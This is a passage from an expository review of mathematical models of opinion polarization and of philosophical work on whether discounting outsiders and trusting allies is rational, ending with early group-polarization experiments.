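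These numbers determine whether a small shared lean grows or fades. On average, a person hears (1 + r)m⟨a⟩ people per step. If everyone has the same small lean, reinforcement adds c × K × (1 + r)m⟨a⟩ times that lean, while fading removes the lean once. The two balance at the critical value

c = 1 / ((1 + r)Km⟨a⟩)

With K = 3, m = 10 and r = 0.5, this threshold is 1/(1.5 × 3 × 10 × 0.041), or about 0.54. Below it, everyone returns to neutral, even if they all start on the same side. An isolated, like-minded group can therefore lose its opinion in this model, which is impossible in the Partisan Confidence model if the group's members keep talking.

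Above the critical value, the outcome depends on homophily. The chance of contacting someone falls with the distance between the two opinions, raised to a power called the homophily exponent. If the exponent is 0, people choose contacts at random. If it is 3, they are eight times as likely to contact someone half as far away. Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with opinions spread evenly between −1 and +1 and found three outcomes:

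- **Neutral consensus:** with c = 0.05 and an exponent of 2, everyone went to 0.
- **One-sided extremism:** with c = 3 and an exponent of 0, everyone ended on the same side, many far outside the starting range.
- **Two camps:** with c = 3 and an exponent of 3, the population split into two opposed groups.

Interaction strength and controversy thus determine whether people move away from neutral opinions, and homophily mainly determines whether they all move to the same side or split into two camps. Two camps formed even when opinions started between −0.1 and +1.9, with only about one person in twenty initially against.

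The split lasts a long time but is not permanent. Unless homophily is very strong, simulated populations eventually end up on one side. The average time this takes grows at least exponentially with the homophily exponent, because the camps rarely interact. For strong homophily, the time was too long to simulate.

The researchers compared the model with Twitter discussions of abortion, gun control and Obamacare, each with 1,838 to 4,828 users. They estimated each user's opinion from the political leaning of the news sites the user linked to. In all three discussions, opinions had two peaks, users mostly followed people with similar opinions, and more active users were more extreme. The model reproduced all three patterns.

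The second match is unsurprising because the model assumes homophily. The third is more interesting because it follows from how people hear back from those they contact. Suppose everyone has settled on the same side, with K = 3 and c = 3. If we use average contact rates, a person with activity 0.01 settles near an opinion of 1.4, and one with activity 0.5 near 8.7, because the active person gets far more replies. In the Twitter data, however, extreme opinions could instead lead people to post more. The comparison also covers about a week of posts on each issue, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion moved as the model predicts.

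### New arguments

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, follow persuasive arguments theory and model the arguments people exchange, which Baumann and colleagues leave out. Each person keeps a fixed number of arguments in mind, and their opinion is the average of those arguments, counting +1 for each one in favour and −1 for each one against. In a conversation, the listener adopts one of the speaker's arguments at random. If it is new to them, they forget their oldest one.

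Suppose Ana and Ben each remember two arguments for a new road and one against, so both have an opinion of +0.33. Both worry about noise, but they have different reasons for wanting the road. If Ben mentions the noise, Ana's opinion doesn't change. If he gives one of his reasons in favour, Ana forgets her oldest argument, and she moves to +1 if that was the noise and otherwise stays at +0.33. If Ben is equally likely to give any of his arguments, and each of Ana's is equally likely to be the oldest, she has a 2 in 9 chance of moving to +1 and no chance of becoming less favourable.

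If Ana and Ben also have different objections, Ben might pass on one Ana hasn't heard, and she might forget a reason in favour. She then has a 2 in 9 chance of moving to +1 and the same chance of moving to −0.33, so on average she doesn't move. If they have the same reasons in favour but different objections, she can only become less favourable. Talking to an ally therefore makes people more extreme on average only if allies can offer each other more new reasons for their shared view than new objections to it. Mäs and Flache built this condition into the experiment they used to test the theory.

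Without it, chance and homophily can still produce extremes. In one simulation, each of 100 people started with five random arguments on each side, so everyone's opinion was 0 and would have stayed there under averaging. By chance, some people picked up more arguments in favour and others more against. Because homophily was very strong, they then talked mostly to people who had drifted the same way and heard fewer objections over time. After 30,000 conversations, or 300 per person, the population had almost completely split into camps at +1 and −1.

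A complete split requires strong homophily. Mäs and Flache simulated groups of 20 people 500 times at each of several levels of homophily. At level 3, where people choose someone half the opinion scale away one eighth as often as someone who agrees with them, only one run ended in a complete split. No runs did at lower levels, and the share that did rose at higher levels. A single conversation with an opponent can do lasting damage to a camp's unity because the listener may repeat the new objection to friends. Splits were rarer when people could remember more arguments, because they then remembered objections for longer.

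When allies run out of new arguments, their shared opinion can still be moderate, because they may all remember the same mix of arguments for and against.

### Approval and visible choices

People can also reinforce one another without exchanging arguments. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) presents a model in which people learn from approval. Each person privately keeps a value for saying yes and a value for saying no, and usually says whichever has the higher value. The value of what the speaker said then moves 5 percent of the way toward +1 if the listener agrees, or toward −1 if the listener disagrees.

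If Ana's value for yes is 0.1 and she says yes to 20 people in a row who all agree, the value rises to 0.68. It keeps rising toward 1 even if every listener is only slightly in favour, because Ana learns which side each listener is on but not how confident they are. She occasionally tries saying no, and the disapproval lowers her value for no toward −1. Among people who all agree with her, she therefore becomes as convinced as the model allows.

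People are less certain when their contacts are divided. If six of Ana's ten contacts say yes and the rest say no, her value for yes settles at 0.2 and her value for no at −0.2. A person who links two opposed groups can keep their own group's opinion but hold it more weakly. Their value for that opinion settles at 0.33 if they have two friends in their own group and one contact in the other, and at 0.82 if they have ten friends and one opposing contact.

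In the approval model, two opposed camps are stable if every member has at least half of their contacts inside their own camp. With equally strong ties, that is a bubble number of 1, far below the 4.24 that two identical opposed bubbles need in the Partisan Confidence model without a discount. The Partisan Confidence model needs more because a camp that loses confidence also loses influence, which speeds up its collapse, whereas a wavering camp in the approval model gives its members as much approval as a certain one.

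This condition shows when existing camps can last, but not how they form. In a simulation with 100 people placed at random on a map and linked to those nearby, convictions first weakened because everyone met people on both sides. Neighbours then came to agree by chance, and convictions grew only after that. In connected random networks without neighbourhoods, everyone ended up on the same side.

Martins (2007) proposed a different explanation, the CODA model, in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems*. Each person privately holds a probability that yes is the better choice, but others see only whether the person chooses yes or no. Observers treat each choice as evidence. According to *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks* (2016), each yes they see multiplies their odds that yes is better by a fixed factor, and each no divides the odds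 by the same factor. In Martins's simulations, the factor was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

Someone who starts out 55 percent sure of yes and sees five yes choices becomes almost 99 percent sure. The people making those choices might also be only 55 percent sure, but the observer can't see their doubt. Nobody discounts anyone, since an opposing choice has as much effect as a supporting one. Yet long agreement is hard to undo. *Mobility and Social Network Effects on Extremist Opinions* (2008) measures opinions in steps from neutral. A person 20 steps toward yes needs to see 20 no choices just to become undecided.

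Each calculation would make sense if every choice were new, independent evidence, but people in the model give a friend's hundredth yes as much weight as the first, even if the friend is only copying them. The Partisan Confidence model has the same weakness.

*Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) finds that letting people reveal their doubts by stating probabilities makes opinions extreme even faster, as long as everyone still assumes that one of two options must be right. How extreme opinions become in these models depends on whether people are trying to choose a side or estimate a value somewhere in between. The experiments on yes-or-no questions and on quantities differ in the same way. Martins (2009), in *The Importance of Disagreeing*, shows that adding people who prefer to disagree with others also weakens the drift toward extremes.

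### The closest relative of the Partisan Confidence model

Shin and Lorenz (2009), in *Tipping Diffusivity in Information Accumulation Systems*, combine forgetting with a scale that runs from −1 to +1. Their rule is

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − f)xᵢ + (1 − |xᵢ|) Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

where f is the share of an opinion that a person forgets in each step. The factor 1 − |xᵢ| keeps opinions from passing the ends of the scale.

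Apart from forgetting, allies in Shin and Lorenz's model have exactly the same effect as in the lite version of the Partisan Confidence model, but opponents have less. In the lite version, an opponent's pull grows in proportion to 1 + |xᵢ|, the listener's distance from the opposite end of the scale. In Shin and Lorenz's model, it shrinks in proportion to 1 − |xᵢ|. The lite version would give the same result if listeners kept only (1 − |xᵢ|)/(1 + |xᵢ|) of an opponent's weight, which is 54 percent at a confidence of 0.3, 25 percent at 0.6 and 5 percent at 0.9. Shin and Lorenz introduce the factor 1 − |xᵢ| only to limit the scale, but it builds in a strong discount on opponents that grows with confidence.

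Forgetting keeps an isolated group from reaching the extreme. If the total influence of fellow members on each person, u, is greater than the forgetting rate, f, the group settles at 1 − f/u. Otherwise it becomes neutral. A group whose u is four times f settles at +0.75, or 7 on a scale from zero to eight, which matches the usual shift from 6 to 7 in real discussions. However, a group that starts at 3 would settle at 1, while real groups usually stop at 2. The model would match both groups only if the second discussion ended before the group settled.

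Now suppose there are two identical groups on opposite sides, and v is the total influence of the other group on each person. They can rest at plus and minus 1 − f/(u − v), but this split is stable only if v is below

u + f/2 − ½√(f² + 8uf)

With f = 0.2 and u = 0.4, the limit on v is 0.088. As v rises toward this limit, the groups moderate from ±0.50 to ±0.36. Slightly above it, a small disturbance makes one group convert the other, and both settle at about 0.59 on the same side. Contact between the groups then ends their disagreement but leaves everyone more extreme than during the split.

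More contact of every kind can instead make a split stable. If u is 0.4 and v is 0.1, the split is unstable because v is above the limit of 0.088. Doubling both u and v raises the limit to 0.33, so the split becomes stable with v at 0.2. Shin and Lorenz call this "more links, less consensus" and suggest that phones and social media might therefore preserve disagreement between communities. In the Partisan Confidence model, doubling all influence only makes opinions move faster. The results differ entirely because Shin and Lorenz's model includes forgetting, which stays the same when influence doubles.

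### Repulsion

In all the models so far, opponents pull people toward their own side or supply objections. Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard proposed a model in 2005 in which distant opponents push people away. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes it as an extension of bounded confidence in which listeners move toward opinions close to their own, ignore those at a middle distance, and move away from those very far off.

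For example, suppose listeners move toward opinions less than 0.5 from their own and away from those more than 1 from their own, each time by a fifth of the gap. A listener at +0.4 moves to +0.48 after hearing +0.8, stays put after hearing −0.4, and moves to +0.64 after hearing −0.8. The person at −0.8 can then move away too, which widens the gap and makes the next move larger. Two camps can reach the ends of the scale this way even if nobody starts there.

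Starnini and colleagues report that the split is strongest when people accept only very similar opinions and ignore only a narrow range of opinions. If they ignore none, the population must end in either consensus or two opposed camps.

With repulsion, isolation has the opposite effect from the one it has in the Partisan Confidence model. If the six mildly agreeing people between +0.2 and +0.4 talked only among themselves, they would compromise, and they would become more extreme only after meeting distant opponents. Homophily makes a split less likely because it keeps apart the people who would repel each other. Repulsion has little experimental support, and *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* found no repulsion even when participants disliked the source.

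Recent work has changed what triggers repulsion and how it acts. In *Doppelgänger Model* (Campo, Motsch and Weber, 2025), a listener who reacts against someone at −0.8 responds as if that person were at +0.8, which keeps opinions from growing without limit. The model also combines repulsion with directional updating, because friendly contacts strengthen each other's opinions. If everyone reacts positively to everyone else, a group that agrees on +0.1 moves to +1. When people react positively to nearby opinions and negatively to distant ones, the population can split in two. But if all starting opinions are close enough for every pair to react positively, consensus is the only possible outcome.

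Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, make the reaction depend on group membership instead of distance. People average the opinions of their own group with the reversed opinions of the other group. Suppose one group starts at +0.6 and the other at +0.2, and everyone gives 80 percent of their weight to their own group. The groups started on the same side of the issue but end on opposite sides, at +0.2 and −0.2, only because people react to who holds a view.

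The split in this model doesn't require a minimum level of isolation or hostility. If people gave only 1 percent of their weight to the reversed opinions, the same two groups would still end at +0.2 and −0.2, though much more slowly. But no one becomes more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start, because people are still averaging opinions, even though some have their signs reversed. Attachment to one's own group and hostility to another can explain division by themselves, but not why like-minded people become more extreme together.

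News sources can add the missing push toward the extremes. Suppose one group's source is always at +0.5 and the other's at −0.5, and people give 20 percent weight to their group's source, 60 percent to their own group and 20 percent to the other group. With ordinary averaging, the groups settle at +0.17 and −0.17. If each group instead reverses the other's opinions before averaging them in, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

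If both sources are at +0.5, the correct answer, hostility instead keeps the groups from reaching it. Each group backs away when it sees the other moving toward +0.5, so both settle at only +0.17. Della Lena and colleagues conclude that giving better information to just one group can push the other further from the truth.

### Extremes from balanced information

A person can also become extreme without a group, as the tipping point in Dandekar and colleagues' model showed. In *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance*, Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch (2025) simulate one person who reads perfectly balanced material and becomes less open as their opinion becomes more extreme. This resembles the growing discount in the Partisan Confidence model, but without a bubble. They add a threshold in the amount of material available.

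In the first version of the model, the reader moves toward an article only if its position is close enough. The maximum distance shrinks as the reader becomes more extreme, from 0.4 for a neutral reader to 0.19 for a reader at 0.5 and about 0.04 for a reader at 0.9. With 10 articles available, there are usually gaps in the range of positions, and the reader often remains moderate. With 100, there is nearly always another article slightly further out. The reader drifts outward by chance and then gets stuck, because moderate articles are now too far away to accept. The effect disappears when the maximum distance is the same at every position.

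The second version uses arguments and takes the strength of the bias from a survey experiment. With five arguments on each side, a reader who believes every argument in favour and none against still has a 32 percent chance of accepting an opposing argument. With 50 on each side, the reader has ten times as much support for their view, and the chance falls to about 1 in 1,800. As the number of arguments grows, the same bias therefore goes from being harmless to making extreme views almost irreversible.

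Removing extreme articles prevents most of the drift in the first version but only delays it in the second, where many mild arguments can add up to an extreme opinion. Deffuant and colleagues call the process speculative until experiments confirm it, and they expect it to affect mainly the minority who read a great deal about an issue.

### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Most of these models can end with two opposed camps, so the final opinions alone can't show which mechanism produced them. The table compares how the main models predict opinions will change before the camps form.

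| Model | What moves a person | Is a discount needed? | Like-minded group in isolation | Contact with opponents | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan Confidence | The speaker's side and confidence | Only if outside opposition is strong | Goes to the extreme | Moderates or converts | Doubling all contact changes only the speed |
| Baumann and colleagues | The speaker's side and confidence, minus forgetting | No | Becomes extreme or fades to neutral | Cancels the pull of allies | Replies make active people more extreme |
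| Mäs and Flache | New arguments | No | Moves outward if members have more new reasons than new objections | Usually moderates | Allies with nothing new to say have no effect |
| Banisch and Olbrich | Approval for what one says | No | Becomes fully convinced | Weakens conviction | Speakers change, silent listeners don't |
| CODA | Other people's visible choices | No | Becomes ever more certain | Undoes one supporting choice at a time | The number of choices matters, hidden doubts don't |
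| Shin and Lorenz | The speaker's side and confidence, minus forgetting | Built in | Stops where influence and forgetting balance | Moderates, then converts | Doubling all contact can preserve a split |
| Jager and Amblard | Distance from the speaker | No | Compromises | Distant opponents repel | People move away from distant opponents |

Some of these observations would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could measure opinions again after a few weeks of silence to see whether they fade, or compare people who post with people who only read. They could also give allies identical arguments and then let them talk. If the allies still became more convinced, new arguments couldn't be the explanation. The experiment by Yue and colleagues comes close to this test, because mild allies tended to raise participants' confidence without giving any reasons.

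A test that controls the order in which people meet would distinguish repulsion from the other mechanisms. Mäs and Flache point out that if people talk first to allies and then to opponents, exchanging arguments should widen the gap between the camps and then narrow it. Under repulsion, opinions should converge first, and the gap should widen once opponents meet. But arguments might first drive a fairly united population apart, and repulsion might take over once the camps are far enough from each other, so the same test could give different results early in a conflict and a few years later.

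## Can it be reasonable to discount outsiders?

Discounting outsiders can be reasonable. When two people disagree, at least one has made a mistake, and someone who is nearly sure of an answer has good reason to suspect that the other is wrong. But people who are nearly sure of a wrong answer can reason the same way, and they then give the least weight to those who could correct them.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

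In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outsiders. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear outsiders, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who think alike. In an echo chamber ("distrustful group" is a clearer name), members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them.

In the Partisan Confidence model, an epistemic bubble corresponds to few outside links, which means a high bubble number γ, and a distrustful group corresponds to a small discount factor d. The match isn't exact, because Nguyen's distrustful members reject people for being outsiders, while the model's discount depends only on which side a speaker takes.

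Nguyen argues that epistemic bubbles and distrustful groups call for different remedies. Contact with outsiders can burst an epistemic bubble, because its members have no reason to dismiss what they hear. In a distrustful group, contact does nothing or makes matters worse.

The model partly supports this view. If members don't discount anyone, the most hostile outsiders can end the guaranteed drift by supplying about 15 percent of all the influence on members. If members keep only a tenth of an opponent's weight, outsiders must supply about 63 percent, and if members keep none, no amount of contact is enough. But contact with opponents can't strengthen a group in the model, because d, the fraction of an opponent's weight that members keep, is never negative.

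Nguyen thinks real people can reasonably discount outsiders because of what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. Suppose a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control all outsiders and will make them deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders do deny it, the leader seems to have predicted correctly. Followers are right to learn little from the denial, because they would hear it whether or not the ghosts existed. For the same reason, the denial shouldn't make them more confident that the ghosts exist.

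Nguyen's main evidence is a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media. His listeners kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with opposing views. Nguyen also points out that many researchers dismiss echo chambers because partisans visit a wide range of news sites. This is evidence against epistemic bubbles, but it can't show whether people trust what they read.

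If distrust is the problem, the remedy is to rebuild trust. Nguyen gives the example of Derek Black, who was raised to be a neo-Nazi leader. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson regularly invited Black to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust Stevenson and eventually left the movement. One case can't show how often this works, and Nguyen leaves open how to build such trust reliably.

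Members of distrustful groups may be careful thinkers. Nguyen calls their reasoning "surprisingly close to rational" and notes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to distrust most people. A teenager raised in a distrustful group may investigate new sources diligently and still reject the good ones, because the teenager checks them against beliefs learned from the group.

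### Disagreement as evidence about a source

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, a listener should give less weight to less reliable sources. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r. Each time the source says yes, the listener should multiply their odds on yes by r/(1 − r). That factor is 9 for a source that is right 90 percent of the time, 1.5 for one that is right 60 percent of the time, and 1 for one that is right half the time.

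Listeners rarely know r, so they have to judge it partly by what the source says. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). The source then contradicts the listener.

| Listener's confidence in their own answer | Probability that the source is good, after the contradiction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% |
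| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 18% |

A convinced listener has a strong reason to trust a source less after it contradicts them, while an undecided listener has no such reason. The discount in the Partisan Confidence model follows the same pattern. But the contradiction should also make the convinced listener less sure. Someone who starts out 90 percent confident should drop to 79 percent, and only later reports from the same source should count for less.

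Differences in trust can also make people's opinions diverge when they see the same evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben are both undecided about a question. Each investigates it, and they publish both results in one report. Ana's result is yes and Ben's is no. Each believes their own method is right 80 percent of the time and the other's is right 60 percent of the time.

Ana multiplies her odds by 4 for her own result, divides them by 1.5 for Ben's, and ends at 73 percent. Ben ends at 27 percent. They agreed before reading the report and disagree afterwards, although neither thinks the other is dishonest or less accurate than chance. CAS LMU's *Polarization and disagreement* describes a similar 2021 result by Henderson and Gebharter.

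Ana and Ben can't both be right about whose method is better. In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) responds to a similar worry by saying that rationality in the standard Bayesian sense only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another. This standard is weak enough that a member of the Mars cult could meet it.

Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere built a simulation program called Laputa, in which people update both their beliefs and their trust by Bayes' rule. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), Olsson used it to generate 1,000 groups whose members trusted one another and leaned slightly toward the same answer. Within ten steps, nearly everyone was almost certain of that answer. When he simulated two such people in more detail, their trust in each other rose along with their confidence.

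Olsson also simulated two honest people who leaned the same way but thought each other wrong more often than right. Each took the other's arguments as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and they became certain of opposite answers. Very slight distrust is enough to cause this. In his later paper, Mary starts out 75 percent confident that the answer is yes and thinks a source is right 54 percent of the time, while John starts at 25 percent and thinks it is right 46 percent of the time. When the source says yes, Mary moves to 78 percent and John to 22 percent. After 20 steps, Mary is nearly certain that the answer is yes and John is nearly certain that it is no.

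Doubt alone doesn't justify John's reaction. Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks a source is unreliable should give it little weight, and should move away from what it says only if the source is wrong more than half the time. Discounting a source is therefore much easier to justify than moving away from its views.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out more generally when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs about a hypothesis in opposite directions. They assume both people agree on how the evidence is produced. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, both people's beliefs must move the same way. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

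In the main example, Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that most experts agree. Bob's figures are the reverse. Because researchers may be biased, both assume that studies give the right answer 90 percent of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if they are wrong. Alice and Bob then read one study on each side.

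Conflicting results are more likely when studies are unreliable, so both Alice and Bob become more confident that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence, so her confidence that the death penalty deters crime moves to 88 percent, while Bob's moves to 12 percent. The example shows how rational reasoning could produce the results of the 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which inspired models of biased assimilation. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned this way.

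Such cases are possible but not typical. When Jern and colleagues filled in the probabilities at random, people moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of trials, even in the kinds of situation that allow it. They also asked 417 people to diagnose a patient from two conflicting test results. Where Bayes' rule called for more confidence, 43 percent of participants became more confident, compared with 22 percent of a control group. Both groups first had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. When people weren't asked that question, the most common response was to become less confident.

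### What mistrust costs a scientific community

Discounting outsiders can make sense for each person and still harm the group. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated scientists who all want the truth and share all their data. The scientists choose between two options, such as medical treatments A and B. They know that A works half the time. B is better, but they know only that it is either better or worse than A by a certain amount.

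Each scientist starts with a random credence, the probability they give to B being better. In each round, those above 0.5 test B a fixed number of times, while the others use A, which produces no new evidence. With full trust, the community always reaches agreement, usually on B. Occasionally a run of unlucky results puts everyone below 0.5, and nobody ever tests B again.

O'Connor and Weatherall then let trust fall as beliefs diverge. Suppose Ian tells Jill about some evidence E, and the gap between their credences is g. Her confidence that the evidence is real is

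P′(E) = 1 − min(1, mg) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how likely she thought the evidence was beforehand, and m is a number that sets how quickly mistrust grows with the gap. She then revises her credence in B by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

P′(B) = P(B|E) × P′(E) + P(B|not E) × (1 − P′(E))

Putting the first formula into the second gives a simpler one:

P′(B) = P(B) + (1 − min(1, mg)) × (P(B|E) − P(B))

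Jill therefore moves a fraction 1 − mg of the way to the credence she would have reached with full trust. This fraction works like a discount factor. If m is 2, it falls to 0 once the gap g reaches 0.5, and she ignores Ian from then on.

The table shows an enthusiast and a sceptic with m = 2. Treatment B works 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. In each of two rounds, the enthusiast tests it ten times and gets seven successes. The two right-hand columns show the results for two different sceptics.

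| | Enthusiast | Sceptic starting at 0.30 | Sceptic starting at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After one round | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| After two rounds | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The sceptic who started at 0.30 is now just above 0.5, so they begin testing B themselves and trust their own results fully. The sceptic who started at 0.25 moved in the right direction at first, but the enthusiast moved faster. The gap between them is now too large for the sceptic to learn anything more as long as the enthusiast stays convinced.

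O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 2 to 20 scientists. Across all settings, 40 percent of runs ended in agreement on B, 10 percent in agreement on A, and 50 percent in a lasting split. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen, and because a single permanent holdout counts as a split. The effect of mistrust is more informative:

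- **m = 0:** the community always agrees in the end.
- **m = 1:** it still always agrees, but takes two to three times as long on average.
- **m above 1:** lasting splits become possible, and more common as m rises. When trust is low enough, they occur in nearly every run, even if B is clearly better.

Higher mistrust also leaves more scientists stuck with the worse treatment. Lack of contact can't be the reason, because everyone sees everyone's data.

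Sceptics who ignore others stop changing their credences but don't become more extreme, as in the bounded confidence models. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which scientists find very distant colleagues so suspect that they move away from what those colleagues' data support. The sceptics' credences then fell below 0.01. Splits became slightly more common, and usually more scientists ended up wrong.

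Mistrust can also spread between topics. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), trust depends on how similar two people's beliefs are on two unrelated questions. People who agree completely about one question may then ignore each other's evidence on it because they disagree about the other.

O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind the dispute over Lyme disease. Most doctors think that a short course of antibiotics cures it, while a minority treat "chronic Lyme" with long courses. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same studies, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group of researchers could review the evidence, since both camps might trust people whose beliefs are closer to their own. In their model, this could work only for a while, because a neutral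 scientist who looked at the data would soon be convinced, and the sceptics would then stop listening to them too.

In the main simulations, mistrust can only do harm because all the scientists are honest and competent. But in the 1950s, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and scientists who discounted its evidence were right to do so. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which one member of a community always produces biased data. The others reach better beliefs if they can learn to give that member less weight.

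Whether a discount is reasonable therefore depends on its basis. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other sources' data, rather than sources whose beliefs differ from one's own. This is harder to do, but it doesn't protect a person's existing errors from correction. It would fail where most sources are corrupt, as they were for the opponent of the Nazis in Nguyen's example.

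### Counting one source many times

Even if members of a bubble have good reason to discount outsiders, that doesn't justify the confidence they gain from one another. Agreement is good evidence only if it adds something new. Nguyen illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes more confident with each one.

The mistake is harder to notice when people do the copying. Suppose five friends recommend a diet that they all heard about from the same blogger, who is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who was undecided should now be 70 percent confident that it works. If they treat the friends as five independent sources, each right 70 percent of the time, they will be almost 99 percent confident.

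A distrustful group may also make the opposite mistake about outsiders. Nguyen notes that conspiracy theories often portray independent experts as mouthpieces for a single source. Suppose five doctors, each also right 70 percent of the time, independently conclude that the diet doesn't work. Someone who has heard both the friends and the doctors should be about 3 percent confident that it works. If they count the friends as five sources and the doctors as one, they will be 97 percent confident. They can make this error even if they think each doctor is as reliable as the blogger, because they are wrong only about who is copying whom.

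In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use the term "persuasion bias" for the failure to allow for repetition. In their model, this bias gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies, because their opinions reach others by many routes. The two mildly convinced friends in the Partisan Confidence model make the same kind of mistake when they talk each other into certainty.

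Friends' agreement can be weak evidence even when nobody copies anyone else. If I choose whom to trust by whether they share my view of the diet, their agreement was guaranteed. But Nguyen accepts that agreement among people who rely on the same experts can be meaningful if they had good reasons for choosing those experts. Most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data themselves, but they are well placed to judge who has.

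Olsson acknowledges that in Laputa, someone who repeats an opinion keeps making listeners more confident. He suggests interpreting each message as a new argument, which is reasonable only for a short discussion.

However, double counting doesn't explain every split. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, whose 2018 study Olsson discusses, simulated 285 kinds of group in Laputa, and all of them split to some degree. The splits remained when people could speak only after receiving new information of their own. But this restriction doesn't remove all double counting, because listeners still treat two people who have both listened to a third as independent sources.

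### Can polarization be both rational and predictable?

In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby (2022) defends both the confidence people gain from allies and their distrust of opponents. Philosophers widely accept that people should become less confident when an equally capable person disagrees with them. By the same logic, Begby argues, people should become more confident when such a person agrees. If everyone in a like-minded group does so, the group polarizes without anyone reasoning badly.

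Begby adds that where misinformation is common, relying on a trusted circle may be a person's best defence, even if it makes public debate worse for everyone. He claims only that polarization can be rational. His argument about agreement doesn't apply to hearing from the same allies again.

Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* raises a different problem for most such defences, including those of Jern and colleagues and O'Connor and Weatherall. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, people can't rationally expect their own opinions to move in a particular direction. Suppose Ana is 60 percent confident that a claim is true, and she asks a friend who is right 70 percent of the time. If the friend agrees, her confidence will rise to 78 percent, and if not, it will fall to 39 percent. Weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, these average 60 percent. If she knew that the friend would agree,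 she should already have taken that into account.

Yet people can often predict how their opinions will shift. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst gives the example of ideological sorting, in which people end up among others who think like them. Someone who joins a strongly partisan community can guess which way their views will move.

The objection is weaker for a group of strangers in a laboratory. A researcher who knows that they all lean the same way can predict the shift, but the participants don't know they agree until they talk, and each can rationally become more confident on finding out. Members of a long-standing bubble can't justify growing more confident this way, because they already know what their friends think.

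Dorst concludes that the standard assumptions are wrong and that polarization can be rational even when it is predictable. He explains in MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree* that people look for flaws in different places and so reach different overall conclusions. *Rational social and political polarization* (2019) instead explains polarization by limited memory. People who can't remember every argument keep those that fit together best, and groups of such people tend to split.

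Both accounts defend people who have considered the other side's arguments and then found fault with them or forgotten them. They offer much less support to someone who dismisses an argument only because an outsider made it.

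## Do real groups of like-minded people become more extreme?

Groups of like-minded people usually do become more extreme, by a modest amount. Nearly all of the experiments cover a single conversation, so they show that opinions start to drift but not where the drift ends. Groups that exchange numerical estimates of facts can instead become more moderate and more accurate.

### The early discussion experiments

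The psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the term "group polarization" in 1969. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, they asked 140 French male secondary school students to rate statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. The students then discussed each statement in a small group that had to agree on an answer, and afterwards rated the statements alone again. The groups became more favourable to de Gaulle and less favourable to Americans, and the shift persisted in the private ratings.

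*Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives average opinions before and after discussion for several such experiments. In one, Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) asked groups to recommend a risky or a cautious course of action in invented dilemmas. In another, Gouge and Fraser (1972) asked whether people agreed with statements on social issues. The table converts the results to the scale from −1 to +1 and omits the sign, so a higher number always means a more extreme average.

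| Experiment | Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | De Gaulle (favourable) | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Americans (unfavourable) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Fraser and colleagues | Dilemmas where most people favoured risk | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Fraser and colleagues | Dilemmas where most people favoured caution | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gouge and Fraser | Statements most people agreed with | 0.55 | 0.71 |
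| Gouge and Fraser | Statements most people disagreed with | 0.27 | 0.31 |

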